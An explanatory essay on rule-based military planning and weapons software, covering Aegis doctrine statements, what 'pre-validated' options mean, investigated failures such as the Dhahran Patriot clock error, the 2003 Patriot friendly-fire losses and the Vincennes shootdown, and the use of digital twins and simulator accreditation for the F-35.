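Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, comes closer to a rule table, and sailors fill in much of it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes the process. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region, then writes if-then rules called "doctrine statements" and enters them at a console. The conditions use data from the radar and other equipment about a track: its position, course, speed, identity, response to an electronic recognition signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example might read, "If an air track is inbound above a certain speed and gives no friendly response, alert the operator." Crews are supposed to revise the statements when the ship moves to another region.

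If a track looks hostile, Aegis can calculate how to hit it and select a weapon without human help, but the Navy doesn't let it go that far. According to Montgomery, the crew writes a pause for human permission into the statements, and a key-operated switch physically disables the missile launchers. In an outline by NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, operators select the weapon.

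Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators about this pause. They regarded the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's, and they didn't trust the system enough to remove the pause. They distrusted it partly because radar can show contacts that do not exist and miss ones that do, and partly because they didn't understand how the doctrine statements interact. She names only one of the officers, a former air-defence instructor, so this is weak evidence about the fleet, but it is consistent with the number of possible interactions. Thirty statements form 435 pairs, and the two statements in any pair may conflict. A crew that can explain every statement may still be unable to predict how the whole set will handle an unusual track.

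Montgomery thinks the pause for human permission is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with an imaginary destroyer whose crew has set Aegis to wait for that permission. By the time the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship launches its interceptors too late to save itself. *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) went further, proposing a design in which a computer would check all the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fight, and people's only role would be to override it. Speed is a good argument for both proposals, but the written rules would have to be right about tracks that their writers had not imagined, and no one would be in a position to catch the exceptions.

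### Three meanings of "pre-validated"

When a maker says that its courses of action are pre-validated, the phrase may describe three quite different amounts of testing.

In the most demanding sense, "approved in advance" means that people tested each plan from start to finish under the conditions in which the planner may choose it. A navy with twelve patrol plans for one harbour could test them all this way, first in simulation and then at sea. The planner would only choose among those twelve.

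A maker may instead have tested each building block, such as "climb to survey height" or "follow the coast", and left the planner to combine them into a sequence in flight. This gives far more flexibility. If a plan has five steps and each can be any of 12 blocks, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 possible plans, but the maker has tested only the 12 individual blocks.

In the weakest sense of "pre-validated", the maker tested only the planning program. Engineers ran it on sample problems, found that it produced good plans, and approved it to produce others. A user of Linguistic Geometry is in roughly this position, able to set limits on the plans but unable to see them all beforehand. The claim may still be worth something, since engineers come to trust most software by testing it on many problems. But a commander who hears "pre-validated" will probably think of the twelve harbour plans.

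The number of situations grows as quickly as the number of plans. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the link is working or the field is open, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. A computer can look up the planner's choice for each one in seconds and confirm that it is never a forbidden option, but a person has to judge whether the choice is a good one. At one situation a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, that review would take almost nine years. Engineers shorten it by grouping situations. If a rule depends on only three of the twenty conditions, each combination of those three covers 131,072 situations, which a reviewer can approve together, provided the other seventeen conditions really don't matter. Trying all 248,832 plans in all 1,048,576 situations would take about 261 billion simulations, or more than eight years at a thousand a second.

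Makers who test blocks hope to avoid that work, but a sequence can fail even if every block in it passed. The simplest cause is something that runs out. Suppose each of five blocks uses a quarter of the battery, and testers began every test with a full one. All five pass, and the sequence needs 125 per cent of a charge. More generally, a tested block is known to work only from the kinds of starting point that the testers gave it. If End(A) is the set of states in which block A can finish, and Start(B) is the set of states from which tests showed block B to work, the tests cover "A, then B" only if

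End(A) ⊆ Start(B)

that is, only if every state in which A can leave the machine is one from which B is known to work. Engineers can check this for battery charge, height and speed. They cannot check it for something nobody recorded, such as a camera lens that fogs during a fast climb.

Rules can also interact across steps. The reconnaissance drone has a fault of this kind that the run above missed. Suppose visibility is 4 km instead of 3. "Continue" and "ask" both score 4, the tie-break selects "ask", and the drone sends its question. A minute later that question is still waiting, which rules out asking again. "Continue" still scores 4 and "hold" scores 3, so the drone flies on without waiting for the answer. The same thing happens at any visibility above 3 km and up to 4 km. A tester who tried each row of the table separately would pass them all. Adding the condition that the drone can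 continue only when no question is waiting fixes the fault, but a tester has to run two consecutive minutes to find it.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) argues that no amount of testing removes such interactions from a complex system. Its main example is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two water pumps. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-relief valve opened, as it should, but stuck open, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover it. A drone with four options is far simpler than a reactor, and thorough testing could plausibly find all its faults. Scharre's argument applies more strongly as makers add blocks, and even more strongly when many machines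 plan around one another.

### What the design guarantees

The strongest guarantee is that the planner never selects an option outside its library. If the planner outputs the number of an entry in a stored list, a few lines of code can reject any number that isn't on the list, and engineers can verify those lines without having to verify the scoring rule. The guarantee assumes that the list installed in the machine is the one people approved and that nothing has corrupted it since. If the planner strings blocks together, the guarantee covers only the individual blocks.

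Many approved options also leave details to be filled in during the mission. "Photograph the vessel at this position" is one entry in the library, but the sensors supply the position. The approval covers the form of the action and any limits on those details, but it does not ensure that the right vessel is there. The limits matter a great deal because a permission to "attack a radar" can be narrow or very broad, depending on the time and area it covers. Scharre shows this by comparing two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and must be launched at a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both used the same faulty targeting program, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target to hit.

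Investigators can also replay the planner's decisions. If the machine logs the software version, the planner's internal state and every fact the planner received, engineers can feed the record back in and should get the same choices, with the scores that led to them. This requires software without the timing races and unrecorded inputs described earlier. To learn whether the facts were true, investigators need other evidence, such as the original images.

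Makers can also bound computing time, but only if they design for it. Checking four options takes a fixed number of operations, so engineers can calculate the longest it could take on a given processor. Search is harder to bound because the number of possibilities depends on the situation. Stilman and colleagues give a time of one to three minutes for a long-term plan, but that is a typical figure, and a machine that must act by a deadline needs a guaranteed maximum.

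All of these guarantees could hold while the drone circles above its blocked runway, behaving as specified but not doing the right thing. Even specialists can easily lose sight of this distinction. Sanders's glossary defines correctness as predictable behaviour "as defined by the system specifications", but in the next sentence describes a correct system as one that "does the right thing all the time".

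Repeatability also has a drawback when a force owns many copies of the same machine. Scharre observes that people make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same one, whereas identical machines in the same situation all will. An unnoticed gap in a rule table therefore affects every aircraft that carries it. But a single correction to the table fixes them all, while training cannot correct every soldier so uniformly.

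### An opponent who learns the pattern

Soldiers have a further objection to fixed rules, which is that the enemy can learn them. Suppose the drone can watch either a northern or a southern valley each night, and smugglers want to cross whichever one it leaves alone. If it chooses by a fixed rule that the smugglers have worked out, they get through every night. If instead it picks the northern valley at random with probability p, the best the smugglers can do is to use the valley it watches less often, and they get through with probability

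max(p, 1 − p)

This is lowest when p is one half. Even smugglers who know exactly how the drone chooses then succeed only half the time. An opponent may also try to steer the planner, as well as predict it, by arranging for it to receive facts that produce a convenient response. Scharre lists such "behavioral manipulation" alongside hacking and spoofing as a risk of autonomous systems. If all the machines run the same rules, a trick that works on one should work on the rest.

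Defenders of fixed rules can reply that the enemy rarely sees the rules. It sees some of what the machine did, but not the facts or internal state behind each choice. The owner can also change the rules before the pattern becomes clear, as Aegis crews do when they rewrite their doctrine statements for a new region. Human crews who follow written procedures also have habits that an enemy can study.

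A planner can vary its choices while staying within a library of options that people have approved. When several options score about the same, it can choose among them using a pseudo-random generator with a secret seed. Engineers who know the seed can replay the mission exactly, and an instructor who needs Morrison's kind of repeatability can use the same seed for each exercise. The crew can no longer predict which option the machine will take, though it still knows the candidates.

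Random choice helps, however, only when two or more approved options are comparably good. Against an incoming missile, one response is usually much better than the others, and choosing at random would sometimes pick a worse one. If the facts leave only one approved option, as they did for the drone at 14:32, an opponent who can create those conditions will know what the machine will do next, whatever the random seed.

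## Fixed-rule weapon software that failed

Weapon software with written rules has had real faults of the same kinds as the invented ones in the reconnaissance drone's table. Official investigators examined four accidents involving such software. A Patriot battery failed to fire at Dhahran in 1991, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in separate accidents in 2003, and the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. The four accidents killed about 320 people.

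### Dhahran and the missing third of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there was running but never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

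The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To turn that count into seconds, the program had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact binary form. The computer calculated with only 24 bits. GAO does not print the value it used for a tenth, but the error figures fit a value cut off after 23 binary places. With 23 places, a computer can store only multiples of 1/8,388,608. A tenth is 838,860.8 of those units, and the computer dropped the 0.8. Each tick of the clock therefore came out too short by

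0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery had been running for over 100 hours. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the calculated time lagged by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

This lag affected where the system looked. The radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would be next. The system then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a small area around the predicted position. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

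A Scud travels well over a kilometre per second, so a timing error of a third of a second misplaces the gate by hundreds of metres. In GAO's table, the gate is off by 687 metres after 100 hours, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. (At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres.) GAO calculated that a target would fall outside the gate after about 20 hours. At Dhahran, the system was searching the wrong part of the sky, so it could not track the Scud.

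If every time in the calculation had contained the same error, subtracting one from another would have almost cancelled it. The program must therefore have combined an inaccurate time with an accurate one. GAO does not say where the accurate time came from.

The rounding had been harmless in the role the Army designed Patriot for, which was shooting down Soviet aircraft in Europe from batteries that would move every few hours to avoid detection. Those aircraft flew at up to about twice the speed of sound. After eight hours, the lag is 0.0275 seconds, in which such an aircraft flies about 18 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place for days and the targets were more than twice as fast.

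On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses its target when the shift reaches 50 per cent, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

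### Two allied aircraft, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

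In simplified form, the software's rule was:

hostile missile = (flight path fits a missile) AND (no friendly reply)

The descending Tornado met the flight-path criteria, which were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat known to exist in Iraq.

The friendly reply comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). A radio sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. The Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that did not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the system before the engines started and found it working. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from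 the United States. A transponder without power might not have replied to that code either. The rule treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder fails to reply just as a missile does.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described the system as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. This crew also had little other information, because it could reach its headquarters only by a radio relay through another battery. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

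DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. Those findings are accurate, but the British board's account is more useful for judging the software because the board also examined why one broken transponder was enough to make an aircraft look like a missile.

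The second loss came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to its carrier. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Patriot batteries alerted a command centre to an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to prepare to launch. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the centre had wrongly designated the jet's path as a missile track. Central Command did not explain in its public summary why the batteries misidentified the aircraft.

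The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed both losses. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. It also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war that took place. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month.

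With about 60 Patriot units in the field, those 41,000 sorties gave up to 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. The true misidentification rate is unknown, but if it were one in a million observations, two or three misidentifications would be expected. Software with no element of chance can have such an error rate simply because misleading circumstances, such as a dead transponder during a steep descent, occur that often.

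The board recommended giving operators more control, whereas Montgomery wanted to remove the pause for human permission from Aegis. The two recommendations suit different conditions. Waiting for a person is most dangerous when many missiles are arriving and least dangerous when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. A fixed setting can suit only one of these conditions, and in 2003 Patriot's setting suited the first while the system was operating in the second.

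### The Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. Most of the information from the ship's equipment was correct. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) drew on the ship's data tapes, which show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The only IFF replies that Aegis recorded from it were in Mode III, which all aircraft can use. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter and that it was descending towards the ship.

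The first mistake probably began with a setting on the IFF console. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, an operator selected its symbol. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the console read IFF replies stayed over the airport, because the operator had to move it by hand. The console then briefly showed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed the code to the airliner, but the investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent it, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal as far as the ship.

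The false report of a descent is harder to explain, because the crewman who made it had a readout that would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. A simpler possibility, also raised in the investigation report, is that he called out the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on what the crewman said without checking the readout in front of him. This happened during a gun battle with Iranian boats, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

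Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the question, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. They were naval officers assessing their own service's equipment, but the tapes support their conclusions. The finding concerns verification, meaning whether the system matched its design, and the investigators also questioned the design itself. The ship's large displays could not show altitude directly, and they recommended that the Navy reconsider this and look for a way to make the IFF reading area follow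 the selected aircraft.

*Machine Failing* (2024) lists both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses among accidents that flaws in software development contributed to. It also cites the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Vincennes crew did misread accurate data, but a display that showed everyone "altitude rising" would have made the mistake much harder to sustain.

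### Four kinds of cause

These accidents had four kinds of causes. Software can calculate a wrong number from correct data, follow a specification that does not suit the situation, or apply suitable rules to false or missing information. People can also misinterpret what the equipment shows them.

| Accident | Wrong arithmetic | Wrong specification | Wrong input | Wrong human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
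| Dhahran, 1991 | A tenth of a second cut short | Written for a few hours at one site and slower targets | None reported | Officials did not work out the 20-hour limit |
| Tornado, 2003 | None reported | Missile criteria far too broad for Iraq | No IFF reply; one set of codes not loaded | Crew trusted the missile symbol |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not established | Automatic protocol a poor match for the war; effect on this case unclear | Encrypted IFF poor in general; effect on this case unclear | Command centre treated the jet as a missile |
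| Vincennes, 1988 | None found | IFF reading area did not follow the aircraft; no altitude on the large displays | A reply, probably from another aircraft, on the IFF console | Crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending |

None of the investigators blamed software that gave different outputs for the same inputs. The Dhahran battery's clock error can be calculated to four decimal places from how long it had been running, and every battery with the same software would have had the same error after the same time. The Tornado met criteria that people had written down. The Aegis tapes match the airliner's actual flight. The F/A-18 case is less certain because the public findings do not explain the original misidentification, so something like a timing race remains possible. However, more than one battery reported a missile, which suggests a shared cause, such as the same rules or the same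 misleading data. A guarantee of determinism would not have prevented the other three accidents, and there is no evidence that it would have prevented this one.

A newer case cannot be sorted this way. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* presents a 2026 shootdown, in which nobody died, as a warning about AI. But it also quotes a retired service member who had served in Kuwait and found the incident puzzling. Establishing what part software played, if any, would require the kind of recorded data that the Vincennes investigators had.

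### Tracing and repairing a fault

Defenders of written rules can reply that people found these faults and could fix them. The Dhahran case strongly supports this reply. GAO's staff read the tracking programs, found the machine instructions that caused the error, and checked the Army's correction by recalculating the times for longer runs. The Army released a corrected version only five days after receiving the Israeli data, and most of the fatal delay came afterwards, in transport.

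The Vincennes inquiry shows how much a good recording adds. Analysts could use the tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second, along with many of the buttons that operators had pressed. But they could not extract data from the system that drove the displays, so even this unusually full record lacked the information investigators needed most, which was what people had seen on their screens.

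Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that engineers can trace a malfunction in Patriot or Aegis is too general, because written rules make a fault traceable only if someone has recorded their inputs. In 1991, Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to connect portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the clock error. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents.

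Finding a fault does not ensure that anyone repairs it. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the services had never fixed the encrypted IFF mode, even though it had failed repeatedly in exercises. Even a simple repair can have a drawback. Narrower missile criteria would have protected the Tornado, but they might have missed a missile that their writers did not expect Iraq to have. Because the criteria are written down, officers can at least see exactly which missiles a change would exclude and debate whether that is acceptable.

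If a trained network had classified the Tornado as a missile, investigators could have reproduced the mistake about as easily as with written rules, provided the network was frozen and the battery had logged its input. They could then have varied the speed or angle of descent until the classification changed, to learn roughly where the network divided aircraft from missiles. But they would have found no list of criteria to compare with Iraq's arsenal, and no single wrong number like the stored value of one tenth at Dhahran.

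Repairing the network would be even harder. Engineers could add recordings of descending Tornados to the training data and retrain it. This might well fix the fault and might also improve the network's handling of similar aircraft that nobody had thought to list. But retraining adjusts weights that the network also uses to classify everything else. The new version might miss a real missile that the old one caught, so the engineers would have to repeat all the earlier tests.

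## How digital twins generate and test options

Someone has to write and test the planner's library of options before the mission. Some suppliers say they do this kind of work in a digital twin. No model matches reality in every detail, although the term suggests otherwise. The claim therefore means little until the supplier states which parts of reality the model represents, how accurately, and for which decisions.

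### What makes a model a digital twin

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as a set of models that mimics a real system, is updated with new data from that system as it changes, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information must flow both ways, so the model's results must also lead to changes in the real system.

An ordinary simulation of an aircraft engine predicts how engines of that type wear under typical use. If an airline also feeds in the temperatures from every flight of one particular engine, the model tracks that engine, but data still flow only from the engine to the model. The model becomes a digital twin once mechanics act on its predictions, for example by inspecting the engine early, and enter what they find. This exchange can be slow and can pass through people. The National Academies count an engine model that engineers update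 after each flight as a digital twin.

The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010, and several experts told the National Academies' committee that it still has no agreed definition. Defence suppliers use it loosely. *Predicting Mission Outcomes with Warfighter Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence* (Burnett, Mathey and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, defines a twin as a "technically exact, virtual replica" built from vast amounts of data. That definition doesn't mention that a twin is updated, and it sets a standard of accuracy that no model of a battlefield could meet. The National Academies ask only that a twin be fit for purpose, with as much detail as the decision requires.

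One of Burnett and colleagues' examples is more modest than their definition. A drone scans the ground with a laser, software turns the scan into a three-dimensional map, and planners use the map to compare a route through forest with one across open ground. If they scan once and work from that map, they have an ordinary simulation with recent data. It comes closer to a twin if planners send the drone back when they doubt a route and use the new scan to correct the map.

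DroneLife's *Omnisys Advances CounterUAS Platform With AI-Driven Mission Planning* (2026), an article based on a press release, describes a "physics-accurate digital twin of the battlespace" for planning defences against drones. The software calculates where terrain, buildings and vegetation would block a sensor's view and recommends where to put the equipment. Users enter the performance figures for their sensors, so the results can be no more accurate than those figures. The article gives no measured error to support the description "physics-accurate".

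The National Academies consider data from the real system essential to building a digital twin, and an opponent does not supply that data. A military twin is therefore at best a twin of the terrain and the force's own machines, joined to an ordinary simulation of the enemy. Even twins of the force's own machines are difficult to build. The US Air Force's research laboratory has a program to build twins of individual airframes, which could show mechanics when each aircraft needs work, but the National Academies found that significant gaps remained before the Pentagon could adopt it.

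### From a model to a frozen library

Suppose a navy wants an unarmed, uncrewed boat to watch a harbour mouth at night and report any vessel that enters without permission. Engineers start with the models. The terrain model contains the depths, shoreline and tides, and the platform model predicts how the boat turns and how fast its battery drains. A sensor model gives the chance of detecting a small vessel at each distance and visibility. An opponent model determines when the intruder arrives and which route it takes.

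Next, the engineers need candidate patrols. Officers can write some by hand and can usually explain why each route makes sense. A search program can produce thousands more by combining short legs between buoys. A learned model trained on earlier patrols could also propose routes. Suppose the engineers end up with 200 candidates from these sources.

Each candidate route is tested over 50 simulated nights, with the tide, visibility, traffic and intruder's arrival drawn at random. The random seeds are recorded so that any night can be replayed. A route is discarded if the boat runs aground or empties its battery on any night. The remaining routes are scored by the share of nights on which the boat reports the intruder.

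Picking the highest-scoring routes also tends to overstate how well they perform. Suppose all 200 routes survive and each would catch the intruder on 80 per cent of nights in the long run. If each route is tested on its own random draw of 50 nights, the top scorer will probably catch the intruder on at least 47, or 94 per cent. The extra 14 points are luck, and an officer who approves the route because of its score will expect too much of it. The engineers can correct for this by running the ten highest-scoring routes again on 1,000 fresh nights each and reporting only the second result.

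The score may also measure the wrong thing. A boat that reports every fishing boat would never miss an intruder, and it would get a perfect score unless false reports lowered it. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* how the Pentagon used enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated their counts to please their superiors, and only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later study thought the measure effective. Even without such a motive, a search program will pick the over-reporting boat if the scoring rule allows it.

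Officers then decide which finalists to approve. The average score alone is a poor basis for this decision, so they also need to see the nights on which each route failed. Those nights may have something in common, such as fog on a falling tide, that should become a restriction on the route's use. Once the officers have approved a set of routes, engineers freeze it as a library with a version number and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the files. The boat's planner can then reject an altered library.

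The last step is to compare the simulation with the real boat. Suppose logs from the boat's first month show that it uses 15 per cent more charge against the tide than the model predicted. The engineers correct the platform model and simulate the ten approved patrols again. Three now end with too little charge, and the officers withdraw them.

More simulation cannot replace comparison with real measurements. Burnett and colleagues write that their model of soldiers' fatigue and performance "has been validated through simulations". Those simulations used synthetic data. Such a test can show that the model agrees with other software, but the developers would need measurements of real soldiers to validate it.

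Field data also create a conflict, because the twin is supposed to keep changing while the library has to stay fixed between approvals. If the officers approved the patrols in March and new data altered the model in April, the March results describe an outdated model. The National Academies conclude that validation must continue for as long as the twin and the real system keep changing. Rerunning every test after every update would be expensive, so a navy might do it only when an important prediction, such as the charge left at dawn, shifts by more than a stated amount. In either case, any record that a patrol was tested in the digital twin needs to include the test date and the twin's version number.

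A good twin is also useful to attackers. The National Academies warn that an attacker could feed a twin false data, or use it to look for weaknesses in the real system that its operators don't know about. Smugglers who stole a copy of the harbour model and the library could simulate thousands of approaches until they found a gap, without risking detection by the boat.

### Learned components behind a deterministic planner

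The boat's planner could consist entirely of written rules even though trained models had shaped everything in its library. One of those models may also have proposed the options. An early example of a model doing this is COA-GPT, an experimental 2024 system that used a language model to draft courses of action, and Gallitelli uses it as his main example of AI in military planning. He expects such tools to produce several options quickly and reduce the workload of commanders and their staffs. But he warns against trusting them too much, because a trained model's reasoning is hard to inspect and a model can fit its past examples so closely that it fails in new situations.

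The US Air Force tested machine-generated courses of action in its DASH experiments of 2025 and 2026. The number of options such software produces matters less than the number a staff could use. Suppose a program drafts 30 options in a minute, an officer needs five minutes to check each, and three are usable. The officer spends 150 minutes checking, or 50 for each usable option. An officer who could write a sound option by hand in 40 minutes would be faster without the program. If 15 of the 30 were usable, checking would take only ten minutes per usable option, and the program would save time.

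Omega, from the Californian start-up Smack Technologies, is a current product of this kind. According to the company's description in *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (Terrill, 2026), a commander uploads intelligence and planning documents and selects units and boundaries. Omega then generates plans that the commander can adjust, with the pros and cons of each. Andy Markoff, the chief executive, says that people sometimes take about a month to build such a plan and that Omega's results "look like what a human would create". All of this is the company's account, supported by a 14-minute demonstration video. The resemblance to human work is convenient for the staff, but it could also make a bad plan harder to spot because it would have the same format as a good one.

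Once people have approved and frozen a patrol, the planner will choose it just as consistently whether a person or a model wrote it. A model's patrol can be harder to review, because an officer can ask a colleague why a route doubles back at the third buoy but may not get a reliable answer from a model. The planner is guaranteed to stay within its approved library only if the generator stops adding patrols before the mission. If it adds them while the boat is at sea, the planner could choose one that nobody has tested or approved.

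A learned component can also play the opponent. Engineers can write rules for the simulated intruder or train a model by rewarding it each time it gets into the harbour. After many thousands of simulated nights, a trained intruder might find a gap that no officer had noticed, which is a strong reason to use one. But it learns about the simulated harbour, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the sensor model has a blind spot beside the breakwater that the real radar doesn't have. The trained intruder will probably find it and come that way every night. Patrols that stay close to the breakwater will then score best, and the library will guard against a weakness that doesn't exist while leaving real approaches less well covered.

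The third use is to save time. Suppose a detailed model of waves and radar echoes needs ten minutes to simulate one night. The two rounds took 20,000 runs (200 × 50 plus 10 × 1,000), so one computer would need 200,000 minutes, or about 139 days. Engineers can instead train a neural network on a sample of the detailed model's results and use it to estimate the rest. If the network takes a second per night, 20,000 estimates take less than six hours.

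The National Academies call such a fast approximation a surrogate model and want developers to measure the uncertainty in its predictions. A surrogate is usually most accurate near the cases it was trained on, but a search program tries unusual routes and keeps whichever score well, including routes that score well only because the surrogate is wrong about them. Engineers can guard against this by running the top-scoring routes through the detailed model, which would take about a week for ten routes on 100 nights each.

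A maker can therefore truthfully say that no machine learning runs on the boat, even if a language model proposed the patrols, a trained intruder tested them and a neural network estimated the waves. A buyer who cares about learned components has to ask both what is installed and how the library was made.

### Accreditation

Before a force relies on a simulation's results, someone has to accredit the simulation, which means officially accepting it for a stated use. Verification and validation supply the evidence, but the decision also involves judgement, because every model has errors and the person who accredits it accepts the ones that remain.

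The stated use matters because an error that is trivial for one purpose can be disqualifying for another. The harbour model that misjudged battery use by 15 per cent would still be adequate for teaching crews to read the boat's display, but it would be unsafe for approving all-night patrols. A supplier who calls a twin "accredited" without naming the use has omitted the most important information.

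The Joint Simulation Environment, which the US military uses to test the F-35 fighter, shows how long accreditation can take. Pilots fly simulated missions in it, and testers score the results. It does not generate options, and it is not a digital twin in the National Academies' sense because it represents a type of aircraft rather than an individual one.

*Joint Simulation Environment* (Smith, 2018), a set of Navy slides, explains why the F-35 needed this simulator. Testers could not carry out many of the required tests on outdoor ranges, and trials with a few aircraft on each side no longer showed what would happen across a whole theatre of war. The design had 14 cockpits inside domes with projected scenery, and software that represented thousands of aircraft, ships, missiles, vehicles and soldiers. Experts wrote the default behaviour of the computer-controlled forces, and users could change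 the tactics without changing the code. A scripted opponent is limited to tactics that someone has thought of, although people could also fly the opposing aircraft from some of the cockpits.

In its report for 2017, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) expected the F-35 simulator to be accredited in the first quarter of 2019 at the earliest. That was already too late for the tests the simulator was meant to support. To protect its schedule, the F-35 program had also deleted some planned test flights, including flights needed to validate the simulator. This saved time in the short run but removed some of the field data on which accreditation depends.

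The simulator had not been accredited by the end of the first quarter of 2019. At one stage the program office was waiting for Carnegie Mellon University, Johns Hopkins University and the Georgia Tech Research Institute to judge whether it was feasible, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Joint Program Office Expects to Receive Analysis on Feasibility*. Breaking Defense (2023) attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. In its report for 2022, DOT&E still considered a target of August 2023 at risk, partly because validation and accreditation might take longer than planned.

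The F-35's executive committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, about four and a half years after the earliest date in the 2017 report. Testers then ran 64 trials in three weeks: 11 against attacking aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined air combat with strikes on ground targets and air defences. The last took place on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre. By then the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

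The committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" and only for this one phase of testing. When the trials began, the simulator had 65 known deficiencies in its models of the F-35, the battlespace and other forces. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the tests would be adequate. That decision was defensible, because a known fault with a recorded workaround is less dangerous than an undiscovered one, and waiting for a perfect simulator would have meant never testing. Outsiders cannot check how much the 65 deficiencies affected the results, because DOT&E's full assessment of the aircraft is classified.

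New aircraft software then required further validation. The 2023 trials used a model of the F-35 with an older version, and the next round will use one that matches release 30R08. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E planned to accredit the updated simulator in fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gave the date as early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Engineers started integrating the new model in August 2024, so even on this schedule the update would take more than two years.

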